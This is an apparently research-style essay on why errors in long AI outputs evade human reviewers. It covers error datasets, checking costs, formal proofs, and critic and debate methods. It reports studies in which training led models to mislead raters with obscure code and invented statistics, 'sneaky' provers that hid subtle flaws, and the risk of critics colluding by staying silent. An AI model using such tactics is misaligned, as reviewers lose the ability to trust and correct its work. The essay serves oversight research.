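Suppose a model is asked whether a customer who bought a coat on 20 January can return it on 19 February. The shop accepts returns up to and including day 30. At step 12, the model treats January as having 30 days and counts 29 days between the two dates. At step 15, it misquotes the shop's rule as "fewer than 30 days". At step 40, it corrects the length of January to 31 days and the count to 30. At step 60, it concludes that the customer is one day late.

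Only the error at step 15 makes the answer wrong, because the model corrects the step 12 error at step 40. A reader at step 12 can't tell whether the model will correct the mistake, so they have to remember it as they read on. The correction may also suggest that the model has checked its work carefully, although it never went back to the rule. A deceptive author could exploit this by making a harmless mistake and correcting it where the reader will notice.

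If the model had not corrected the count, the two errors would have cancelled out. A customer returning the coat after 29 days would correctly get a refund, even under the wrong rule. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify* that models can reach correct final answers through incorrect steps, so a reader who checks only the answer can miss faulty reasoning.

Researchers count these errors differently. Chen and colleagues say DeltaBench's labels omit reasoning errors that the model may have corrected later, so they had their own annotators mark those errors too. Pandit and colleagues count every step that relies on an earlier error as wrong, even if the step itself is valid. One early mistake in a ten-step proof could count as no errors, one error or ten, depending on the dataset, so detection rates from different datasets would not be comparable.

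### What readers find difficult

Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models before designing ReasonDiag, a tool that displays a trace as a diagram and marks possible errors in red. Eight of the nine said they read traces sometimes or often. The researchers gave them a trace that contained errors and asked them to follow the reasoning, find the wrong steps and explain the causes.

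Several participants complained that the trace was too long or had no summary. Four had trouble connecting conclusions to their premises. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model correcting itself, branching off or changing earlier statements.

The participants also looked in different places for errors. One first checked whether the model's plan was reasonable, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third focused on passages where the model repeated itself. In the coat example, someone who looks for key assumptions might catch the misquoted rule, while someone who checks only the plan would probably miss it.

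The researchers then interviewed 16 people who had used ReasonDiag on the baseball trace and a 97-step arithmetic trace. In the arithmetic trace, the model wrote that it had to borrow one from the thousands digit but did not subtract it. It reached impossible digits and went back several times to change its work. Some of these corrections succeeded, but the final answer still depended on the original mistake. A mathematics student found the mistake by following the red lines back from the answer.

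On a seven-point scale, participants gave the tool an average of 6.25 for helping them locate wrong steps and 6.0 for helping them judge whether an answer was correct, but 5.44 for how clearly it showed errors spreading through a trace. One participant said that when many lines crossed, it became impossible to see which steps were connected.

These scores and complaints are reports of difficulty and usefulness, not detection rates. Chen and colleagues conclude that ReasonDiag helps users more than plain text alone, but they had no group that read the same traces as plain text. Zhou and colleagues did make such a comparison, but with solutions of only four to seven steps.

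### What expert checking costs

Researchers who build datasets of model errors pay people to find those errors, so their records give some idea of what careful checking requires. The table compares three of these projects. For FindTheFlaws (Recchia and colleagues), it covers only the part of the dataset in which experts labelled every sentence.

| Dataset | Material | Average length | Checkers | Cost |
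|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | 200 solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems | 9 steps | 52 people, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field | 90 minutes to grade and 63 to review each solution |
| DeltaBench | 1,236 reasoning traces | 16 sections | 74 people with a master's degree or PhD | About $15 per trace |
| FindTheFlaws | 452 solutions in law, surgery and the invented language Lojban | 10 to 13 sentences | Subject experts | "Expensive and time-consuming" |

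Hard2Verify reports that grading and review took about two and a half hours per solution, or 16 minutes per step, and up to four hours for the longest solution. The annotators had an official solution to compare with the model's, and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. Checking a proof of a previously unproved result would probably take longer.

Grading and reviewing one olympiad proof took about 50 times as long as the three minutes that raters of Google's Bard sometimes had per response, though most Bard responses were presumably much easier to check.

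DeltaBench gave each trace to three annotators and two reviewers, and another five people made spot checks. He, Li and colleagues do not report how many hours this took. If the $15 covered everyone's work, it probably paid for much less time per trace than Hard2Verify's two and a half hours per solution. GPT-4 helped the annotators by first dividing each trace into sections and summarising them. Otherwise, they would have had to go through every step separately, which the researchers describe as extremely challenging for long traces.

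The agreement rate between annotators would help show how hard the errors are to find. If two experts often mark different steps in the same proof, at least one of them is missing errors or raising false alarms. He, Li and colleagues had different groups label some of the same traces to calculate this rate, but do not report it. Pandit and colleagues describe three rounds of review to resolve disagreements, but give no agreement rate alongside their timings.

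Some disagreement may come from the questions themselves. In FindTheFlaws, experts marked 222 of 319 medical samples and 120 of 192 Lojban solutions as reliable, meaning they had confirmed that the question and answer choices were unambiguous. Recchia and colleagues also tested only sentences that most experts had labeled the same way.

In Recchia and colleagues' results, the "expert baseline" for the medical questions is a human clinician's performance. For the other two datasets in the same comparison, it is the agreement between OpenAI's o3 model, which had both the correct and the flawed solution, and the people who wrote the solutions about where the first error is. These baselines are easy to misread as human detection rates.

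None of the three projects breaks down checking time by length, so their data can't show whether a trace twice as long takes twice as long to check. Their annotators, unlike ordinary reviewers, also expected errors. DeltaBench used automatic checks to select traces that probably contained mistakes, and 42% of the steps in Hard2Verify were wrong. If people are more alert when errors are common, these projects may underestimate the effort needed to find a single error in an otherwise correct trace.

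### Length and model critics

DeltaBench reports results by trace length, but only for models. Critic models, which point out errors in another model's output, did worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000. Process reward models, which score a trace section by section, performed more steadily as traces grew longer but did worse overall.

Even for models, this is weak evidence of dilution. Longer traces probably come from harder questions, and wrong traces also tend to be longer than correct ones, so the errors in longer traces may be harder to recognise at any length. The critics in the test were also models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models do better. In Hard2Verify, GPT-5 caught 79% of the wrong steps and wrongly rejected 6% of the correct ones, while the weakest critics accepted almost everything.

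We can't use the results for critic models to predict how well people would do, because people and models have different weaknesses. People get tired, have limited time and can choose to skip sections. He, Li and colleagues found that several critic models failed to follow the task instructions.

None of these studies measured how often people catch the same planted error in traces of different lengths. The closest evidence is an experiment by Baum and colleagues, in which developers found a similar mistake less often in a large code change than in a small one.

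DeltaBench would be a good starting point for a direct test because its annotators have already marked which sections of each trace are useful. Researchers could plant one error in a correct trace, then make a shorter version by removing only sections that the argument doesn't need. They could give some participants the same time for both versions and others time in proportion to length, which would separate the effect of length from the effect of time per line.

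### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an unreleased model and covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check proofs. OpenAI acknowledged that proofs that had not been formally checked might contain errors.

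The release contained much more than mathematicians could check quickly. Checking all 722 manuscripts would take one person about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, even if each took only the two and a half hours that an olympiad solution took in Hard2Verify. Research proofs usually take far longer, and in many fields only a few people know enough to check them.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (for example, a plus where there should be a minus). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A careful reader of either of those two might have missed the error unless they also checked the construction. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

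It isn't clear how many of the errors in OpenAI's math papers were found by people. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* says that researchers identified errors in some of the papers after their release. But according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. The audit may have used people, software or both. The Fakti.bg article also cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results were released without full verification.

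The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. That figure includes only problems that somebody found and OpenAI acted on in the first days, so it is neither an error rate nor a detection rate.

Some of the manuscripts may also be too hard to read for anyone to check properly. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal editor. This is one person's view of one paper. But a proof in a public repository stays there even if nobody has managed to follow it, because no editor has to accept it first.

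### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker such as Lean is the most direct answer to the problem of length, at least in mathematics. An author writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and the software checks that every step follows from the definitions, the basic axioms and results it has already checked. It checks line 60,000 as strictly as line 6, so an author can't hide an invalid step among valid ones.

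Formal proofs can be much longer than ordinary ones because they have to include details that mathematicians usually leave out. In Hard2Verify, if a model wrote that a second case followed "by a similar argument", annotators had to work out whether it did. A Lean proof has to establish the second case as well, which may add hundreds of lines. Nobody needs to read those lines to know that the theorem follows.

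People still have to check that the theorem matches the author's claim. Suppose a model writes a valid 5,000-line formal proof that the refund program accepts every return made fewer than 30 days after purchase. The shop's rule also allows returns on day 30. The theorem doesn't cover those, so it is true even though the program wrongly rejects them. The reviewer can ignore the 5,000 lines of proof but has to compare the theorem with the shop's rule, which takes perhaps a minute.

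The reviewer also has to read the definitions and assumptions behind the theorem. If the formal definition of "return" covers only unopened goods, the theorem covers fewer cases than it seems to. If two assumptions contradict each other, the theorem applies to no real case, but the checker will still accept the proof. Lean also lets an author leave gaps in a proof, with a warning, so the reviewer should confirm that none remain.

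Checking the definitions a theorem depends on is usually much less work than reading its proof, but it can still be a lot. A theorem in advanced mathematics may depend on hundreds of lines of new definitions, and a small error in one of them could be as hard to spot as a wrong line in a program. If a deceptive author knew that software would check the proof, they would put the error in the definitions instead. Surrounding it with many correct definitions could make it harder to find, although the reviewer would have far less text to search than in the full proof.

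A manuscript might claim a result for all cases while its Lean formalization proves it only for some, and a reader who sees that the proof has passed a formal check may not compare the two. Mathematicians also want to know why a result is true, whether it matters and how they can use it. Mint reports concerns that AI-generated solutions may not be clear enough for others to build on.

Most AI output has no formal version. ReasonDiag is designed to apply a similar check to ordinary reasoning. A language model translates each step into formal logic, and a program called a solver tests whether the step follows from its premises. The solver is reliable, but the translation may not be. The solver also rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption, even a harmless one. A separate part of the tool looks for evidence on factual claims.

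Chen and colleagues tested these checks on the 13 traces they had split into sentences. On average, the tool marked 80% of the wrong sentences in a trace, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were wrong. A reader therefore has to check about three marked sentences to find one real error. If they read only the marked sentences, they will miss about a fifth of the errors.

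## Whether models learn to write errors that reviewers miss

If developers reward the outputs that people approve, a model may learn to make the kinds of errors people overlook, even without planning to deceive them. Experiments have found this with complicated programs and convincing arguments. There is much less evidence that models learn to hide errors through length.

### How approval can select for missed errors

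Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer trains a model to write refund programs, and raters have ten minutes to approve or reject each one. They approve 90% of correct programs, 70% of programs with a silent defect and 10% of programs that visibly fail. Suppose also that each round of training makes a type of program more common in proportion to how often raters approve it, which is a crude simplification.

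| Type of program | Chance of approval | Share before training | Share after one round | Share after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 60% | 77% | 83% |
| Silent defect | 70% | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| Visible failure | 10% | 20% | 3% | 0.3% |

Training reduces the share of faulty programs from 40% to 17%, but nearly all the remaining errors are silent defects. The raters' detection rate drops from 60% to 31%, even though they check as carefully as before.

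The result is worse for problems the model can't solve. If half of its attempts have a silent defect and the other half fail visibly, one round of training raises the share with a silent defect to about 88%. Raters then approve 63% of the programs instead of 40%, even though every program is still wrong.

Length could spread in the same way. Suppose raters approve 70% of short programs with a silent defect but 85% of long programs with the same defect, because they have less time per line. If the model starts by writing equal numbers of each, the long ones outnumber the short ones by seven to one after ten rounds. This doesn't require the model to represent why long programs do better, but it happens only if raters do approve long faulty programs at a higher rate.

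### Training on human approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training misleads real people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Both models were small, each with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, which score outputs by imitating human judgements. The task-specific one imitated people who had judged similar answers and arguments without a time limit. The general one imitated users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' replies.

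The researchers did not have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because student programmers in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests. The reward's correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between the verdicts of different students.

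The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and ten students to judge the programs. Reviewers had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after training | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
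|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The approval figures for wrong outputs cover only the questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, reviewers ended up doing worse than chance.

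Training barely improved the models' correctness, but reviewers' overall approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 for programs. This resembles the example of problems the model can't solve, where only approval rises.

Training seems to have made right and wrong outputs harder to tell apart, rather than just making reviewers more lenient. Every mistaken verdict is either an approved error or a rejected correct output, so the changes in approval and in mistaken verdicts together show how much each contributed. If correctness stayed exactly the same, the share of outputs that were correct but rejected fell by about 1 percentage point with the general reward, stayed level for programs and rose by about 5 points with the task-specific reward. If reviewers had only become more lenient, they would have rejected clearly fewer correct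 outputs.

Carelessness doesn't explain the results either. Reviewers used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

To check whether the flawed rewards were the cause, the researchers also trained models to give correct answers and write programs that passed every test. Reviewers' approval of wrong outputs then rose much less. This supports the idea that models learn to exploit whatever the reward doesn't measure.

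The programming result is less certain. It comes from only ten students, and although nine of them made more mistakes after the model was trained, the change only just reached statistical significance. The reward was also designed to mimic reviewers' habit of running simple tests, whereas a company would normally collect ratings, from which a reward model would learn such habits. Both models are much weaker than current ones, which might make fewer errors but might also find better ways to exploit a flawed reward.

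### Complexity, not length

After training, the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. Reviewers could often find the mistake in a clearly organised program by reading it. When they could not follow a program, they relied on their own tests, which the trained model's programs often passed.

In one case, the original model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests, while the trained model's program passed only 27%. The original model's program was clearly organised, so its mistake was easy to find. The trained model's program used nested loops and passed every test the reviewer wrote.

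The trained model was also less likely to write code that might read past the end of a list, a common mistake that reviewers looked for first. Its arguments about the passages were less often self-contradictory than the original model's, and they included invented statistics that reviewers found convincing.

Wen and colleagues do not report how long the outputs were before or after training, so their results are evidence about complexity and persuasion rather than length. A program with fewer helper functions can be shorter, because it has fewer definitions, or longer, because it repeats code. The researchers have published their code, so others could rerun the training and measure the length of the outputs.

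### Training on correct answers alone

Models' outputs can become harder to check even when the models aren't rewarded for reviewers' approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible.

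OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that raters made nearly twice as many errors on a highly trained model's solutions as on those of a less trained one. Raters' accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve. In the main experiment, 75 raters made nearly 16,000 judgements. The researchers gave raters 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and warned them that they might not have time to read everything.

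This is what we would expect from dilution, since the solutions got longer and the time limit stayed the same. But the solutions also became harder to understand, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and confusion.

Some of the raters' errors may also have been reasonable objections. Kirchner and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but asked raters to judge the whole solution, so a rater who rejected a garbled argument with the right answer would have been marked wrong. The results do not include separate detection and false-alarm rates, so it isn't clear how many of the extra errors were missed mistakes.

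The researchers then tried to train a model whose solutions people could check, a property they call legibility. They used a strong model as the *prover*, which writes solutions, and a much weaker one as the *verifier*, which predicts whether each solution is correct. The prover earned rewards for solutions that convinced the verifier. These had to be correct when it played a helpful role and incorrect when it played a "sneaky" one. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on data that included the sneaky solutions written so far.

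By the end of training, raters judged the helpful solutions as accurately as they had judged the original model's, but the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

They suggest avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite its solution for the reader. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports an attempt at this that made solutions easier to follow without any loss of accuracy. It leaves tests with human readers to future work.

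Legible solutions can be longer. In one problem that OpenAI published as an example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The original model solved it in two sentences, while the helpful prover used nine short ones after five rounds of training. The original model also found Shawna's age by squaring 3, which happens to give the same result as multiplying Aliya's age by three. The longer solution showed the multiplication, so a reader could compare it with the question.

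### Models trained to deceive

The sneaky prover is closer to a deceptive author, because the researchers told it to introduce a subtle flaw and rewarded it when the flaw worked. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. One solution to a problem about lemonade sales included paragraphs on what the word "lemonade" and the seller's motives might imply.

Later solutions had fewer and less obvious flaws. When GPT-4 scored small portions of each solution, the average score rose over the rounds, but the worst portion still scored very low. The prover had learned to surround a flaw with sound reasoning. This resembles planting an error among correct material, although Kirchner and colleagues don't report that the sneaky solutions became longer.

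The problem about Shawna's father shows the change. After one round, the sneaky prover multiplied 9 by 5 and got 36, which a reader can reject without looking at the question. After three rounds, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and did all the arithmetic correctly. To catch that error, a reader has to compare the solution with the question, much as the refund reviewer has to compare the program with the shop's rule.

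Raters also became less accurate on sneaky solutions over the rounds, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot in which ten raters had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

In the same pilot, raters judged solutions from a model trained only to convince the verifier, whether or not its answers were right. This setup most resembles ordinary RLHF. Raters' accuracy did not change significantly over the rounds, so tricks that fool a weak model may not fool people.

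Training against a very weak verifier produced obvious padding. In a published sample, the model answered the question about Shawna's father with a long string of sentences offering to define "useful concepts", "useful notations" and "useful naming conventions", then concluded that the answer was 385 dollars. A prover may learn to pad if its verifier accepts padding, but almost any human reader would have rejected this solution.

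### Rewards for length

Many models write long answers for reasons unrelated to hiding errors. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small models with RLHF on three sets of preferences. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions and from 59 to 94 in conversations.

To find out how much of the improvement in reward came from length, they compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained on general questions, 27% in conversations and 53% on technical questions. The rest came from writing longer answers.

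They also trained models by rewarding them only for approaching a target length. These models beat the originals in 56% to 64% of comparisons, while models trained with ordinary reward models won 58% to 63%. The judges were language models standing in for people, and may have favoured long answers. But they did not judge on length alone, because the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% to 57% of the time.

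Wen and colleagues cite the lower quality of the model trained on upvotes for technical answers, but that model beat the original in 58% of these comparisons, so the loss of quality is less clear.

The preference for length was hard to remove. For general questions, the researchers balanced the training data so that people preferred the longer answer no more often than the shorter one. The reward model then stopped favouring long answers, but its agreement with people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. It had apparently learned little about people's preferences besides length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) also found a strong correlation between length and reward across 4,000 outputs, using a reward model trained on different data.

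Rewards like these lengthen both correct and incorrect answers. Dilution probably matters little for answers of 230 tokens, but the same preference for length could matter more if it carried over to programs and reports that already take hours to check.

### Wordiness and wrong answers

Models may also write more when they are unsure. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) asked 14 models questions whose correct answers had at most three words, and told them to reply as concisely as possible. GPT-4 still gave an unnecessarily long answer about half the time.

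The wordy answers were less accurate than the concise ones, scoring 27.6 percentage points lower on a set of questions about research papers. The score measured how much of the correct answer a reply contained, which tends to favour longer replies, so the true gap may be larger. Wordy answers also had higher measured uncertainty on all five sets of questions.

Some of the extra words came from models trying to cover several possibilities. When asked what costumes some teenagers have to wear, one model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the correct answer was bunny costumes. But Zhang and colleagues counted any reply of more than three tokens as wordy, so their results are weak evidence about reports or programs. Harder questions may also make answers both longer and less accurate.

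Comparing reasoning traces on the same problems reduces the second difficulty. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) had two small reasoning models answer 150 mathematics problems ten times each, and kept the problems that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. The wrong traces averaged 5,541 more tokens than the correct ones for one model and 5,910 more for the other. Both differences are larger than the average length of a trace in DeltaBench.

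The models may have kept writing because they were stuck. Yi and colleagues show one trace that broke down into repeating "Wait" under a limit of 16,000 tokens. If many wrong traces ended like this, they would account for part of the gap, and a reviewer could easily reject them. The average therefore doesn't show how much longer a trace tends to be when it ends in a plausible wrong answer.

### Length as a warning

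A reviewer who knows that wrong answers tend to be longer can use length to decide what to check. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Twelve of the wrong answers are unusually long, and so are 16 of the 80 correct ones. A long answer then has a 43% chance of being wrong, while a shorter one has an 11% chance. (These figures are also invented.)

Because errors are more common in long answers, the reviewer should spend more time on them or ask the model to try those questions again. This can partly make up for dilution, which leaves the reviewer less time for each line of a long answer.

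The warning depends on comparing the same model's answers to similar questions, because a long answer to a hard question may be normal. Rewards for length also weaken the warning, because they make correct answers long too. A deceptive model could avoid the warning by writing equally long answers whether or not it was hiding an error.

### Padding as concealment

None of these experiments documents a model lengthening its output to hide an error from a person. The closest case is the rambling solution written for the very weak verifier, but it is a single example and would not have fooled a human reader. The sneaky prover learned to make its flaws more subtle in order to deceive, but no one measured whether it also used length.

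To show that a model pads its outputs deliberately, researchers would first need to compare its outputs on the same task when it has something to hide and when it doesn't. If the outputs were longer only when it had something to hide, and reviewers caught fewer of the errors in them, the model would be using length to hide errors. Showing intent would take further evidence, such as a plan in the model's reasoning trace, because training can produce the same pattern without any plan.

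The difference between intent and habit also matters for detection. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small program that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It detected flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger in the prompt. It did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own model, which had only learned to win approval.

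## Critics, debate and limits on length as help for reviewers

A reviewer without time to read 800 lines can still catch an error in them if someone else points it out. Researchers have therefore trained critic models to search for errors for a human judge. Other proposals have two models debate in front of the judge, or shorten the work before a person sees it.

### What critics find

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested a critic on summaries of at most a paragraph, each covering one aspect of a passage of roughly 1,400 to 2,600 words. Workers listed every fault they could find, without a time limit, and some also saw up to eight criticisms from a model. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading. Their writers had included a flaw that was hard to spot, recorded it, and later checked whether other workers had found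 it.

| Misleading summaries | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found (detection rate) | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated from the rows above) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The critic raised the detection rate by two-thirds, a difference probably too large to be chance. But workers with its help still missed more than half of the planted flaws. They also made more invalid criticisms, because they wrote more criticisms overall and about the same share were wrong. Most of the critic's suggestions were about things the summary left out, which is useful because omissions were the errors people caught least often in Park and colleagues' experiment.

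McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT to review programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs, trying to choose ones that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then reviewed the same programs without help. Their reviews took a median of about 50 minutes, but CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did.

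The critics also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than the contractors. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, though still more than people working without it. So the human reviewer mainly helped by removing bad comments. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own.

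McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims was more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include an invented one. They could adjust the length of the critiques to include more real bugs or fewer invented ones, but did not know which balance would help human reviewers most.

CriticGPT also found problems in answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem in one of these answers, contractors who saw the critique lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The gap exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers where CriticGPT reported a problem. Some contractors may also have believed a false criticism.

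Neither experiment tested whether a critic makes up for dilution, because the summaries were short and the programs in CriticGPT's training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens. McAleese and colleagues say contractors missed bugs mostly because they made few comments, did not know particular software libraries, and faced bugs that were hard to spot. Lack of time does not explain why contractors who spent 50 minutes on a program of that length missed the bug.

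In the closest test to a fixed attention budget, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, and could not run the code. An early critic did not help them significantly, probably because it couldn't find the bugs either.

### From searching to judging

Suppose a critic flags line 640 for rejecting returns on day 30, when the shop still accepts them. The refund reviewer can check this in a minute by comparing that line with the shop's return rule. Because the critic has done the searching, the reviewer spends time checking its comments instead of reading every line.

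The search model gives an idea of how much this could help. At the speed in the earlier examples, a reviewer with ten minutes has about a 6% chance of finding one wrong line among 800. Suppose a critic finds the error 80% of the time and lists it among five comments. The reviewer takes two minutes per comment and recognises a correct one 90% of the time. The chance of catching the error is then 72%. (These figures for the critic and the reviewer are invented.)

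But if the critic makes 20 comments in random order and the reviewer has time to check only five, the chance of catching the error falls to 18%. The reviewer now has to find the correct comment among wrong ones, just as they had to find the faulty line among correct ones. Saunders and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model score its criticisms and showing workers the most promising ones first.

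A critique can also be almost as long as the work it criticises. In CriticGPT's training data, the models' critiques averaged about three-quarters of the length of the programs. A reviewer might as well read a program that short directly. A critic saves reading time only if its comments grow more slowly than the work.

OpenAI's later code reviewer is designed to make fewer comments. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in return for more reliable comments because developers ignore tools that raise too many false alarms. They judge a comment worth making if the expected benefit of a correct one exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm.

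Suppose that fixing a bug early saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes ten more. A comment is worth making if it has at least a 29% chance of being right. If fixing the bug early would save 100 hours, the threshold falls to about 0.3%. A reviewer worried about deliberate sabotage should therefore want to see some very uncertain warnings that would only annoy a developer looking for ordinary bugs.

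By October 2025, the tool was reviewing more than 100,000 code changes a day outside OpenAI. Inside the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This is some evidence that the comments are useful, but it doesn't measure what share of errors the tool catches. Some authors may have made a harmless change just to satisfy the tool.

Critics could also help with scientific reviewing, where human reviewers miss many errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) presents a benchmark of papers with inserted errors and an AI reviewer that found more of them than the other systems tested. Participants in its user study thought the tool would help their work, but that doesn't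 show they would catch more errors with it.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on manuscripts from one venue. It concluded that current models may be useful for suggesting comments under human oversight, but are not suitable for scoring papers, screening them or checking their figures.

### When the critic fails

A critic that misses an error can leave the reviewer worse off than having no critic. The reviewer may spend all ten minutes on five harmless lines the critic commented on, or approve the program without reading it because the critic made no comments. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and want teams to treat a clean review as only one layer of defence.

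Helping people who already trust a model is also hard. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people judging a system they know is usually right, and concludes that giving them meaningful help is not straightforward. In one study, participants could research a GPT-4 answer online, and some also received advice from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. A model that misunderstands a subject may well give misguided advice about checking its own answer.

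The problem is worse if the critic shares a deceptive author's aims. It could comment on spelling and variable names and never mention line 640. The critique would look careful, so the reviewer would have even less reason to search. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which tests a method where one model questions another about its answer, acknowledges that the method assumes the answering model honestly defends its best answer. If the two models colluded, the method's measure of confidence could become useless or even misleading.

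OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer use the same underlying model for different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model has learned to evade its own checks, but say they have no clean way to measure this directly, so they compare the reviewer's comments on AI-written and human-written changes. Authors changed their code after 46% of comments on changes written entirely by the model, against 53% for human-written ones. The researchers regard the reviewer as similarly effective on both.

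This comparison covers only the comments that the critic makes, so it would not reveal a critic that does not report certain errors. A better check would plant known errors in the model's own code and count how many it reports. Trębacz and colleagues did something similar with bugs that people had already found. The reviewer caught more of these bugs in human-written code than in the model's code, especially when it had little computing time. The researchers suggest that the model's code may be harder to check, which seems more likely than collusion.

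A critic may also fail to explain a flaw that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could describe what was wrong, and found no clear sign that the gap was closing as models improved. McAleese and colleagues, by contrast, studied code and trained a separate model to detect tampering in programs. In the tenth of cases where that model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Using both kinds of model could therefore catch more errors than using either alone.

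Critics from different developers would be less likely to share aims. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* suggests that a combination of different models may also detect more errors, even if one of them performs poorly. But models trained on similar text can miss similar errors, and every extra critic adds comments for the reviewer to read.

### How debate narrows a dispute

In a *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to judge work they could not check themselves. Debate resembles using a critic, except that the model being criticized can reply, and the two sides keep narrowing their disagreement until the judge can settle it.

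Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a debate about a large code change. The opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right. The opponent disputes one step, where the function calls a library of existing code, and says that the library doesn't behave as the author claims. The author cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company uses a different version. The judge then only has to find out which version the company uses.

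The judge's work grows very slowly with the length of the argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and in each round the opponent says which half of the remaining steps contains the flaw. After ten rounds, only one step is left. An argument of a million steps would take 20 rounds.

Recchia and colleagues review several experiments in which judges reached more accurate verdicts after a debate than after hearing from a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. Most of these experiments used questions about stories that the judge could not read in full, which is somewhat like a reviewer having no time to read a long program. But the studies mostly measured verdicts, so some winning debaters may have argued persuasively without identifying a real flaw. Recchia and colleagues also warn that models may learn to choose whichever answer is easiest to defend, even if they rate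 another as more likely to be right.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

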